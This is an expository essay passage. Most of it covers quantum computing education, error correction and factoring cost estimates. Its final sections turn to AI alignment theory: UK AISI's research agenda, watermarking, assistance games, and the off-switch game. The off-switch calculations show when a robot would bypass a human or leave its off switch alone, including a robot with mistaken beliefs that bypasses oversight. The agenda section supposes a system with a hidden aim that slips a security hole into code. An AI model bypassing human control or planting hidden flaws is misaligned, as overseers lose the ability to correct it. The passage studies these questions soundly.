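People still complain about the barrier. *Quantum computing from a mathematical perspective* (2018) is written for mathematicians put off by the "language gap" that separates their subject from physics and computer science. Mahmud and Goldsmith (2025), in *A Minimal Introduction to Quantum Computing*, leave out the physics entirely but still find that the subject challenges people with a computing background. They also believe that designing good quantum algorithms requires some physics, which Fenner and Mermin would dispute. The steady supply of introductions suggests that no single book removed the difficulty, though it doesn't prove that entry is as hard as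 it was in 2000, since every subject needs new introductions.

### What American courses teach

*The interdisciplinary quantum information classroom* (Meyer, Passante and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2021 survey of the instructors of 28 introductory courses in the United States. Of the 27 courses that had already run, seven required Mermin's book, six required Nielsen and Chuang, and nine required no textbook. The rest used other books, none of which appeared in more than two courses. Even instructors who assigned the two leading books generally found Mermin too mathematically dense for undergraduates and thought Nielsen and Chuang required too much physics.

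*Introductory quantum information science coursework at US institutions* (Meyer, Passante and colleagues, 2023) reports a second survey, covering 63 introductory courses in autumn 2022. Every course taught qubits, 98% taught the Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates, and 97% taught circuit diagrams. All 58 instructors who answered the detailed questions on mathematics covered Dirac's notation, so Fortnow was right about its adoption. Only 71% of the courses covered the physical devices, and 49% covered complexity classes.

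The researchers took their list of topics partly from Mermin's book and from Nielsen and Chuang, so some overlap with the textbooks was inevitable. But instructors could mark any topic as not covered, and often did. The courses therefore share a vocabulary of states, gates and circuits, but about half omit the theory that computer scientists built on it.

Courses listed in computer science departments differed from the others on a few topics:

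| Topic | Computer science courses | Other courses |
|---|---|---|
| Shor's factoring algorithm | 100% | 68% |
| Density matrices, which describe qubits whose state is partly unknown | 41% | 83% |
| Commutators, which show how much the order of two operations matters | 30% | 84% |
| Quantum sensing, the use of quantum effects to make precise measurements | 0% | 34% |

Computer science courses tend to leave out topics that matter more for building and testing devices than for designing algorithms, which is roughly the division Mermin proposed. The departments taught the same things on most other topics.

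Despite the abstraction, the subject was still taught more often in physics than in computer science. In the 2022 survey, 36 of the 63 courses appeared in physics catalogues and 22 in computer science catalogues, with some in both. In the 2021 survey, 17 of the 28 instructors worked in physics departments and six in computer science.

### Students without physics

Of the 28 courses in the 2021 survey, 18 required no university physics, while 21 required linear algebra. Mathematics was the most common difficulty for students, reported by 17 of the 27 instructors who had taught their course, and 14 of these mentioned linear algebra. Ten instructors reported difficulties with quantum mechanics and only one with programming.

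Meyer and colleagues also interviewed six of the instructors and gave them pseudonyms. "Franz", who taught mainly computer science students, said they could easily multiply large matrices but got lost when he combined the states of several qubits without writing out the numbers. Dirac's notation confused them too. "Carl" pointed out that linear algebra courses usually skip the rule for combining systems, which DiVincenzo had found missing from physics textbooks.

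The interviews give some support to Mermin's claim that physics students have no great advantage. "Edwin" saw no benefit from a semester of quantum mechanics, because his university's course began with wave functions, which did little to prepare students for finite lists of amplitudes. "David" found that earlier study of quantum mechanics was a poor guide to how well students did. But "Ben" had one computer science student who had never taken modern physics and struggled more than the rest. These are teachers' impressions of their own classes, and nobody compared otherwise similar students with and without physics.

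Students who pass such a course are also far from ready to do research. None of the six instructors expected students to invent quantum algorithms, and Franz thought that would be too hard for his. He had started teaching the subject with essentially no background in it and still found research papers difficult to read. He worried that his course might be twenty years out of date and he would not know.

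### Replacing linear algebra with lists of balls

If linear algebra is the main obstacle, a book can leave it out, as *Q is for Quantum* does. In this short book, Terry Rudolph, a physicist and a founder of the quantum computing company PsiQuantum, represents 0 by a white ball and 1 by a black ball. He writes a superposition as an unordered list of balls, some of which may have a minus sign.

His version of the Hadamard gate is a box that turns a white ball into the list "white, black" and a black ball into "white, minus black". If a white ball goes through two of these boxes, the first gives "white, black". The second turns the white ball into "white, black" and the black ball into "white, minus black", so the full list is "white, black, white, minus black". Black and minus black cancel, leaving only white. This matches the earlier table of paths, where two Hadamard gates always returned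 a 0 to 0.

The lists leave out the factor of 1/√2 in the Hadamard gate. This is harmless when every item in the list goes through the box, because they would all carry the same factor. A controlled Hadamard gate acts on only some items, so their factors would differ, and Rudolph acknowledges that his rules cannot handle that gate directly. The rules do work for the Hadamard and Toffoli gates, which are enough to build any quantum algorithm.

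Rudolph has tried the method on 12- to 15-year-olds, usually for a few hours at science fairs and camps. He admits that this is an idealised setting and calls his book a "proof of principle". He reports that the readers most likely to find it confusing are those who already know a little quantum mechanics, for example from a year or two of university courses.

In *On the Design and Implementation of a Quantum Architectures Knowledge Unit*, German, Pias and Xiang (2023) suggest starting a computer science course with Rudolph's lists and moving to linear algebra halfway through the semester. They report that a summer school at Virginia Tech and two online courses from the University of Chicago already build on his approach. This shows that teachers find the method usable, but not how much their students learn. Students will still need matrices and kets to read research papers.

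### Shor's result, money and the textbook

The first wave of computer scientists entered quantum computing before Nielsen and Chuang's textbook appeared. James wrote in 2001 that research had grown remarkably over "the last five years or so", which puts the start of the growth about two years after Shor's factoring algorithm and four years before the textbook. Fortnow recommended a 1997 issue of the *SIAM Journal on Computing*, half of which was about quantum computing. Grover's algorithm and the polynomial method also date from the 1990s, so their inventors worked without the book.

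Shor's result is harder to separate from the model. Bernstein and Vazirani presented their theory in 1993 and Shor announced his algorithm in 1994, which left too little time to see whether the theory would have attracted many people on its own. It did attract a few, including Simon and Shor, before anyone knew that a quantum computer could factor large numbers. Shor's result then gave people outside that group a reason to learn the model.

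Funding followed, but its effect on the early field is difficult to measure. Military agencies had an obvious interest because factoring would break widely used codes. Fenner thanked the US Army Research Office for supporting his work, but this shows only that some of the money reached a complexity theorist. Funding was also not fully independent of Shor's result, which prompted much of the interest behind it.

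Funding and jobs better explain the recent growth in teaching. Meyer and colleagues report that until recently, almost all courses were for doctoral students in theoretical physics. They attribute the spread of undergraduate courses to demand from companies and to the National Quantum Initiative Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018. By then, Nielsen and Chuang's book had been in print for 18 years. For *Disparities in access to US quantum information education* (2023), Meyer, Passante and Wilcox searched the catalogues of 456 American universities and colleges in 2022 and found 45 degree and certificate programmes in the subject at 35 of them. Some universities had started earlier. *Achieving a quantum smart workforce* (2020) describes courses in the physics and computer science departments at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that go back to 2008.

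The book itself probably made the field easier to enter for people who already wanted to join it. Bennett predicted that a student could spend a year working through it alone and then be ready to do serious research. Nobody has compared such students with similar ones who lacked the book. The publisher calls it one of the most cited books in physics, but researchers who learned the subject elsewhere may also cite it for standard facts.

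Personal contact also mattered. A talk by Vazirani helped interest Shor in the subject. Fenner's physics-free introductory article began as a talk at an October 2002 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. Fortnow, another computer scientist who already knew the subject, suggested the talk the night before and then invited Fenner to write it up for a computer science bulletin.

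## What the circuit model leaves out, and when that matters

The textbook rules assume that every gate works perfectly. If each gate in a real device works with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a circuit of 1,000 gates runs without a failure about 37% of the time. For 10,000 gates the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and for a million it is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁰, which is too low to overcome by repeating the computation.

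The model also lets a gate act on any two qubits, whereas on many chips only neighbours can interact. Bringing together two qubits from opposite corners of a 100-by-100 grid takes nearly 200 swaps, each made of three controlled-NOTs. In an ion trap, distant qubits can interact through the vibration of the whole chain of atoms. DiVincenzo warned in *The Physical Implementation of Quantum Computation* that such an intermediary adds noise and may stop gates from running at the same time.

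The circuit model counts an algorithm's steps but doesn't specify how long each step takes. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes a superconducting machine that completes a round of error correction in a microsecond. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) assumes that measuring an atom takes a millisecond. A billion consecutive steps would take about 17 minutes at the first speed and 12 days at the second.

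Control and measurement also cause errors and delays that the circuit model leaves out. If the pulse that carries out a gate switches on too abruptly, it can push an atom into a third energy level, but the model includes only two. Some gates also have to wait for an ordinary computer to process an earlier measurement. The superconducting design allows ten microseconds for this, ten times as long as a round of error correction.

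Limited connections and slow gates leave BQP unchanged, because they lengthen a computation by at most a polynomial factor. Noise is more serious, since the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of gates.

### DiVincenzo's criteria

The circuit model describes a device only if the device can do what the rules take for granted. In 2000, DiVincenzo, then at IBM, listed five conditions:

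1. The device has well-understood qubits, and engineers can add more of them.
2. It can set its qubits to 0.
3. The qubits keep their quantum state for much longer than a gate takes.
4. It has a universal set of gates.
5. It can measure a chosen qubit.

He added two conditions for devices that exchange qubits. The devices must be able to convert a stationary qubit into a moving one, usually a photon, and deliver it intact.

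Even recognising a qubit can be difficult. Two quantum dots, which are tiny traps for electrons, make only one qubit if they share a single electron. Its two states are the electron being in the left dot or the right. The dots can be mistaken for two qubits because, if 1 means an occupied dot and 0 an empty one, an experimenter can produce an equal superposition of 01 and 10, which looks like an entangled pair. But two qubits could also be put in a superposition of 00 and 11, which is impossible here because those states contain different numbers of electrons. According to DiVincenzo, mistakes of this kind caused several proposals to fail.

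The second condition applies throughout a computation, because error correction uses up a steady supply of qubits freshly set to 0. Early machines that used the magnetism of atomic nuclei in a liquid factored 15 without meeting this condition. Their builders did not cool the molecules to a known starting state, and DiVincenzo concluded that the method could not scale up until someone did.

The third condition concerns decoherence, the gradual loss of a quantum state to the surroundings. Once a qubit with amplitudes (1/√2, 1/√2) has fully decohered, it behaves like a tossed coin, so a Hadamard gate no longer returns it to 0. DiVincenzo thought a qubit had to last 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a gate.

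Measurement can be less reliable, because controlled-NOTs can copy the final 0 or 1 onto two more qubits. If each measurement is right 90% of the time, measuring all three qubits and taking the majority gives the right answer 97% of the time.

### The threshold theorem

According to the threshold theorem, a noisy circuit can simulate any ideal circuit as accurately as required, provided that the error rate per gate and per time step is below a fixed value and errors in different places are only weakly correlated. A computation of a billion gates therefore doesn't need qubits that last for a billion gate times. The number of qubits and the running time grow only by a factor that is a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or gave an early proof in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*, including a version in which only neighbouring qubits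 interact.

*Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* gives the main idea. The machine stores each qubit in a block of several and keeps checking the block for errors. If the code can repair any single error, the block fails only when at least two errors occur between repairs. For a physical error rate p, this happens with probability of about C × p², where C depends on the number of harmful pairs of errors. The machine can then treat each block as a single qubit and encode it again. With C = 100, the estimates are as follows:

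| Levels of encoding | Error rate if p is 1 in 1,000 | Error rate if p is 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 billion | no protection |

The threshold here is 1/C, or 1 in 100. Below it, each level of encoding reduces the error rate by a larger factor than the level before. In this example, the factors are 10, 100 and 10,000. With seven qubits to a block, each level multiplies the number of qubits by seven, so three levels need 343 physical qubits for each qubit in the ideal circuit.

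Error correction turns a circuit of T gates into one with about T times a power of log T gates. This is still polynomial if T is, so a machine with noise below the error-correction threshold can efficiently solve the same class of problems, BQP, as a noiseless one. Theorists who study BQP can ignore noise for the same reason they can ignore the choice of gates.

But nobody can prove mathematically that a real device meets the theorem's conditions. Besides low error rates and weakly correlated errors, the theorem requires fresh qubits and the ability to run many gates at once. Aharonov and Ben-Or put their threshold at about one error in a million operations, far below what any laboratory could achieve. Better codes have raised it. Simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) give a threshold of 0.7–0.8% for the surface code, a relative of Kitaev's toric code on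 a flat grid.

Overhead that grows as "a power of the logarithm" can also be large. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* notes that repeated encoding often needs 1,000 or more physical qubits for each ideal one. Daniel Gottesman showed in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Overhead* (2013) that, with suitable codes, this ratio need not grow with the length of the computation. *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with constant overhead for general noise* (2025) extends the result to a wider range of errors. For large enough circuits, the ratio can be made arbitrarily close to 1, though getting closer may require a lower error rate.

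### Landauer, Unruh, Haroche and Raimond

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in the mid-1990s that a quantum computer resembles an analogue machine. An ordinary chip pushes each voltage back to its standard value for 0 or 1 at every step, which removes small errors. A quantum computer's amplitudes have no standard values to return to, so their errors would build up.

In *Reasons to believe II*, Aaronson replies that amplitudes behave more like probabilities than like voltages, because the operations on them do not magnify small errors. This answers only part of the objection, since small errors still add up without being magnified. Error correction supplies the missing reset. Its checks compare the qubits in a block without revealing the amplitudes they store. If one qubit has rotated slightly too far, the check forces the block into either a state with no error or a state with a complete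 flip, which the machine can undo.

In *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers*, William Unruh analysed qubits in contact with warm surroundings. He found that better insulation allows a proportionally longer computation only if the computation finishes within a time set by the temperature. Beyond that time, more insulation helps very little. His calculation did not include error correction, which removes errors during the computation instead of preventing them. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg, commenting on Aaronson's post, called Unruh's paper the last good sceptical paper and credited it with leading to the discovery of error correction.

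Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who experimented on single atoms and photons in Paris, knew about error correction when they published their doubts about quantum computing in 1996. They expected correction to become extremely difficult beyond a few gates, because it needs many more qubits and operations, all of which can fail. The threshold theorem shows that correction can work in principle if error rates are low enough, but only experiments could show whether a device can reach those rates.

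Several experiments have now shown error rates falling as the error-correcting code gets larger. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026) reports results from Helios-1, a trapped-ion machine built by Quantinuum, using codes of distance 3 and distance 5. The distance is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can corrupt the stored information undetected. Moving to distance 5 cut the error rate by a factor of about 9, with a wide plausible range of 6 to 17, to roughly 7 in 100,000 for each encoded two-qubit operation. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that errors also fell with distance on an IBM chip, but only on selected patches of it.

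The predicted improvement therefore does occur at small sizes, and Haroche and Raimond were too pessimistic about the first steps. However, the Quantinuum test used only operations that a classical computer can simulate efficiently. Factoring a large number also takes billions of gates. Six more ninefold reductions would bring the error rate to about 1 in 8 billion, which is roughly low enough, but nobody has shown that the reductions continue that far.

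### Kalai's conjecture about correlated noise

The mathematician Gil Kalai doubts the assumption that errors are only weakly related. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), he revisits a proposal he made in 2006. He conjectures that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, there is a small probability t that noise completely randomises both at once. He expects t to be about as large as it is for a gate that acts directly on the two qubits.

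Standard noise models differ from Kalai's prediction when the two entangled qubits have never interacted directly. For example, a controlled-NOT from qubit 1 to qubit 2 and another from qubit 2 to qubit 3, followed by a measurement of qubit 2, can entangle qubits 1 and 3. If each gate randomises its own pair with probability 0.005, independently of the other gate, noise randomises both 1 and 3 with probability 0.005², or 1 in 40,000, whereas Kalai predicts a figure close to 1 in 200.

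The difference matters because error-correcting codes entangle many qubits that have never interacted. Kalai considers a simple model in which, for each pair of qubits, noise hits at least one with probability t and both with probability t/3. He proves that, for large numbers of qubits, the probability that noise hits at least a quarter of them at once is at least about 2t/9, or about 1 in 900 for t = 0.005. If errors were independent, this probability would shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grew, but in Kalai's model it does not, so a larger code would give little extra protection against such events.

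One objection is that entanglement between two qubits cannot itself affect the noise on them. Kalai replies that it does not have to, because he claims that any physical process able to entangle them also exposes both to shared noise. Another objection comes from experiments in which the accuracy of a whole circuit falls with the number of gates, just as it would if errors were independent. Kalai answers that these experiments measure how often no error occurs, and do not show how many qubits an error affects when there is one. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it gives no evidence for his conjecture.

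The conjecture is still open, and current machines could test it with three qubits. Experimenters would entangle two of them through the third, try 16 starting states and reconstruct the noise from the results. Kalai concedes that few experimenters are likely to spend time on a conjecture they consider so improbable.

His broader predictions have done less well. Kalai (2019), in *The Argument against Quantum Computers*, predicted that near-term devices would produce neither good error-correcting codes nor a computation beyond the reach of classical computers. Several groups have since claimed such a computation, starting with Google in 2019, although Kalai disputes Google's statistics. The falling error rates in the Quantinuum and IBM tests count against his prediction about error-correcting codes. Those tests do not directly measure the correlations in his conjecture, and rare events that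 hit many qubits at once could still limit larger codes.

The computer scientist Oded Goldreich objected that the circuit model counts each gate as one step, however many of the 2ⁿ amplitudes the gate changes. In 2004 he suggested that complicated states require more physical resources than the model assumes. Aaronson, in *Are Quantum States Exponentially Long Vectors?*, asked sceptics to name a property that separates the states experimenters have already made from those in Shor's algorithm. Goldreich thought that people who accept the model should have to justify counting every gate as one step. Aaronson's request is more useful, because experimenters can try to make states beyond any limit a sceptic proposes.

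### How the cost of factoring fell

Factoring has been known to be in BQP since 1994, but a bank cannot determine from that when to replace its encryption. RSA-2048, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring 2,048-bit numbers. Shor's analysis shows that the qubits his algorithm needs to factor an n-bit number grow in proportion to n and the gates in proportion to n³, but it does not give the constants.

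Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå worked out the constants in 2019. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives their totals for an error-free circuit as about 6,190 qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates. With error correction, they estimated that the computation would need 20 million physical qubits, or about 3,200 for each qubit in the circuit. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million for the same type of hardware, in exchange for a longer computation. He changed the arithmetic, stored idle qubits more compactly and found a more efficient way to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates require.

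Later estimates are lower still, but most of them assume different hardware:

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumptions about the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, links between neighbours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | Flat grid, links between neighbours |
| Pinnacle design, February 2026 | under 100,000 | nearly a month | Each qubit has links to ten others |
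| Xue and Covey, May 2026 | 500,000 | 16% longer than in one module | Separate modules of atoms share 100,000 entangled pairs a second |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | about 23,000 | 3.14 days | Qubits never flip between 0 and 1 |

*Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cites a March 2026 estimate as low as 10,000 qubits, using movable atoms. These estimates do not form a single trend. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the Pinnacle design relies on codes that nobody has simulated extensively and that lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred. The cat-qubit design can also run faster with more qubits, finishing in 1.25 hours with about 611,000.

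The drop from 20 million qubits to under a million is the clearest case, because the hardware assumptions stayed similar. A twentyfold saving does not change the complexity class, but it could bring a working machine years closer. Researchers are also still reducing the number of gates. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes circuits, found with the help of language models, that need fewer than half as many Toffoli gates as the 2019 design.

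### When overhead cancels a square-root speed-up

Constants matter even more for Grover's search, which reduces N checks to about √N. Suppose a quantum check takes 1,000 gates in sequence, with a ten-microsecond wait for each gate, or a hundredth of a second in total, while an ordinary processor does the same check in a ten-millionth of a second. Ignoring small factors, both machines would take about 17 minutes to search ten billion inputs.

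Using more ordinary processors makes it harder for the quantum computer to keep up. It matches 1,000 processors only on a search that takes 12 days, and a million processors only on one that takes about 32 years.

In 2021 Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google made detailed estimates of this kind for error-corrected machines. They concluded that square-root speed-ups would give early machines no practical advantage unless error correction improved greatly, but that speed-ups reducing N steps to the fourth root of N looked much more promising. The theorem about √N queries remains true, but practical advantage depends on running time, not just the number of queries.

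### Programs that break the quantum rules

Programmers usually add another abstraction on top of the circuit by wrapping a group of gates in a named function, which they then use without looking inside. *When Abstraction Breaks Physics* (Zhao, 2025) describes three ways this habit, borrowed from ordinary software, can go wrong.

The simplest example is a function that hides a measurement. A programmer who calls it between two Hadamard gates expects the qubit to return to 0 but gets a random bit instead. A second function entangles two qubits by applying a Hadamard and a controlled-NOT. It produces the intended pair only if both qubits start at 0. If one of them is already entangled with a third qubit, the function changes that relationship too.

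Zhao's third case is a function that applies a gate only if some ordinary condition holds, which he says may break the rule that gates must be reversible. This example is weaker, because a program that checks the condition while building the circuit produces one of two valid circuits. The programmer could still go wrong by expecting the check to happen later, during the quantum computation.

Zhao gives conceptual examples but does not count how often such mistakes occur. In each example, someone who wrote out the gates would see the problem, so the circuit model is not at fault. Zhao proposes labeling functions by whether they measure or entangle qubits, so that software can warn about unsafe combinations.

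Some familiar instructions do not carry over to quantum computers. One is the conditional jump, which ordinary programs use to move to a different line if some condition holds. Charles Yuan, Ági Villányi and Michael Carbin proved that a quantum computer cannot support it in its usual form, as MIT's *A blueprint for making quantum computers easier to program* reports. If a program can reach line 10 either from line 9 or by a jump from line 3, the line number alone does not show where it came from, so the step is not reversible. In their alternative, the quantum control machine, all instructions are reversible, including jumps.

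### Layers that expose some of the hardware

Di Matteo, Núñez-Corrales and colleagues (2024), in *An Abstraction Hierarchy Toward Productive Quantum Programming*, want to replace the single circuit description with three layers, which they adapt from parallel computing:

| Layer | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Programming model | The algorithm as a set of subroutines | "Put these qubits in an equal superposition" |
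| Execution model | Ideal gates and the operations of an error-correcting code | A Hadamard on each encoded qubit |
| Hardware model | The device's own gates, links and pulses | A laser pulse on one ion |

Most people would work in one layer, but they should be able to find out how the others affect them. Di Matteo and colleagues compare this to programming a machine with several processors. The programmer doesn't need to know how the processors keep their copies of memory consistent, but should know that two processors can slow each other down by writing to neighbouring memory locations.

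Some researchers consider the circuit too low-level for most programmers, who in ordinary computing work with whole numbers and rarely think about the logic gates that add them. They suggest that the lack of a higher-level model may explain why people have found so few quantum algorithms. This is a guess, and Simon and Shor developed their algorithms without such a model.

The layers are not yet fully separate. The best error-correcting code depends on which qubits the hardware can connect, and the choice of code affects which gates need few resources and so how algorithms are designed. The decoder belongs partly to the execution model and partly to the hardware, because it has to keep up with the device's measurements. Di Matteo and colleagues present their hierarchy as an intermediate step and expect hardware changes to keep disrupting the software above it.

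## Attempts to model "doing what people want" mathematically

For all that it leaves out, the quantum circuit model gave computer scientists five things, and each can serve as a test for a proposed model in AI alignment:

1. A finished theory to abstract from, namely quantum mechanics.
2. Rules that fit on a page, covering states, gates and measurement.
3. Results that survive changes of detail, such as a different set of gates.
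4. Problems with checkable answers, such as factoring a number or proving a limit on queries.
5. A route from theorem to device, through the results on approximate gates and error correction.

Alignment does not yet have a finished theory. Resolution, a non-profit founded by alignment researchers in June 2026, calls the understanding of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) an unfinished scientific project. Its founders also say that no non-profit working on alignment theory has affected how companies train their most advanced models, so alignment also lacks a route from theorems to working systems. Theory might still do better on smaller parts of the problem.

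### A British plan to recruit outsiders

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a plan for finding such parts. Its May 2025 research agenda starts from the safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe. The institute's alignment team sketches safety cases that no one can yet complete and looks for the gaps. It then tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as complexity theory, and to fund experts in that field who do not yet work on alignment.

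One sketch concerns a form of training meant to make a system honest, in which AI systems debate each other. A developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave similarly after release.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

A complexity theorist can assume that training works and study what the game rewards, while a neural network specialist can study the training separately.

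Some of the gaps are still too vaguely defined to hand over to theorists. For example, if someone asks an AI system for a program, exponentially many programs may do the job, and a system with a hidden aim could pick one that contains a security hole. AISI would like an algorithm that prevents this by choosing among the acceptable programs with the right kind of randomness, but nobody has defined "the right kind". AISI admits that many of its listed problems are not yet concrete enough to work on, though it believes the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as alignment has now.

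UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts research questions by discipline and advises readers to go straight to their own field. This advice would not work in a quantum computing textbook, because every reader needs the same chapter on states and gates.

AISI pays for the work through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged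 from £50,000 to £1 million.

The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who plan to apply the theory of incentives to the rules around AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. UK AISI lists Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented interactive proofs, among the fund's advisers. The fund has attracted established researchers from other fields, but it is too early to know whether people who train AI systems can use the results.

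UK AISI had promised a second call for summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The page reports over £27 million for more than 60 projects in the first round, while Resolution, whose founders include members of AISI's alignment team, puts the fund at £30 million. Resolution is also hiring theorists, using the grant described in its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

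### Aaronson's objection

In October 2025, Aaronson gave a talk at an AISI workshop on what theoretical computer science could offer alignment. He published it that December as *Theory and AI Alignment*. When OpenAI recruited him in 2022, its alignment team hoped that theorems such as IP = PSPACE, Shamir's result on interactive proofs, would help. The team wanted to know whether a person, as the weak checker in such a proof, could force a far more capable AI to tell the truth.

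But such theorems begin with a claim stated mathematically. "The first player can force a win in this game" has an exact meaning once someone specifies the circuit and the order of turns, while "This AI will be nice and will do what I want" has no exact meaning. Aaronson said of the task of finding one, "Isn't that, like, 90% of the problem?" His objection is sound, because a proof system cannot verify a claim that nobody has stated mathematically. AISI's own agenda also lists a formal definition of honesty as an open problem, since a system can be honest and still be wrong.

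Aaronson still hopes that theorems about proof systems will be useful. Theorists can already solve problems whose goal is easy to state, and his best-known work in AI safety, a method for watermarking text, is an example. A language model chooses each word at random from several likely ones. Suppose "big" and "large" each have probability 1/2. The method picks between them using a number computed from a secret key and the preceding words, rather than a truly random number. The choices look random to anyone without the key, so the quality of the text does not suffer. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that the words in a long watermarked text match them more often than chance would explain.

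OpenAI never deployed the watermarking method, but Google DeepMind uses a very similar one in its Gemini models. Watermarking solutions can therefore be both checked and used in products. But identifying which system wrote a text does not make that system do what people want.

Aaronson spent most of his career on quantum computing before joining OpenAI on a two-year leave. He now also leads a group on theory and alignment at the University of Texas at Austin. His former student Paul Christiano also came from quantum complexity theory. In 2012 the two published a scheme for quantum money, which relies on nobody being able to copy an unknown quantum state.

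*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes Christiano's later career. At OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's responses and training makes highly rated ones more likely. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is looking for a theoretical fallback in case current methods fail.

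Neither man brought a ready-made model. Aaronson says that after a few years he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can do, only a collection of separate problems. He asks alignment researchers to send him more problems so his group can act as a "theory consulting shop".

### Assistance games

One response to Aaronson's objection is to leave the person's goal unstated and treat it as an unknown quantity. In an assistance game, the person knows the goal, usually written θ, and the AI system has to infer it from what the person does. Alan Fern and colleagues described such games in 2014. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed them in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, use these rules:

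1. Chance picks a starting situation and a goal θ from a fixed probability distribution. Only the person sees θ.
2. The person and the assistant each choose an action. The assistant can take into account everything that has happened so far.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, the two actions and θ.
4. The situation changes, with probabilities that depend on the actions, and the next step begins.

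The aim is to find the behaviour that maximises the average value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it comes one step later.

These rules fit on a page, and they are flexible. In a programming task, θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. A good assistant has a reason to ask questions, because the answers help it earn more reward. It also gains nothing by fooling the person, since the reward depends on θ itself, whereas under RLHF a response that fools the rater can earn a high score.

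An outsider can also connect the game to known mathematics. Once the person's behaviour is fixed, finding the best assistant is equivalent to a standard problem in which a single decision-maker sees only part of the situation, and the hidden part includes θ. Such problems can be as hard as any in PSPACE, so the game can be hard to solve even when it is completely described.

The model still has to specify how a person with a given θ behaves. If someone on a diet orders a cake, the assistant cannot tell from the order alone whether the person wants cake or wants to keep to the diet and has slipped. An assistance game therefore replaces the problem of defining what people want with the problem of describing how their actions depend on what they want.

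### The off-switch calculation

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot considering an action can take it immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting at once gives an average of

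0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

A human who always knows which case holds will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Deferring to this perfect judge gives

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, even though it has no separate rule about obedience. This earns it 2 extra points on average, because one time in ten the human prevents a loss of 20.

The advantage of deferring depends on the robot being unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the robot were certain that the action was worth between 5 and 15, a perfect judge would always say yes, so deferring would gain nothing.

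Real people also make mistakes. If the human judges wrongly with probability e in either case, deferring gives

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%.

| How often the human errs | Average value of deferring | Best choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | Defer |
| 10% of the time | 7.9 | Defer |
| 18.2% of the time | 7 | Either |
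| 30% of the time | 5.7 | Act at once |

The value of deferring also depends on which mistakes the human makes. If the human always allows good actions but sometimes fails to stop bad ones, deferring is never worse than acting. If the human always stops bad actions but sometimes blocks good ones, deferring stops being better than acting at an error rate of about 22%. In this example, most of the loss from human error comes from blocked good actions.

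*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats a related case, in which the human first sends the robot information about their preferences and the robot uses it to estimate their values. The paper includes a proof that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is fallible, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough, as the 30% row shows.

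### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

So far the robot's probabilities have been correct. Now suppose the action is harmful 10% of the time, but the robot believes the figure is 1%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it bypasses the human. With the true probabilities, acting is worth 7 and deferring 8.45, so the robot makes the wrong choice even though it follows the rules of the game correctly.

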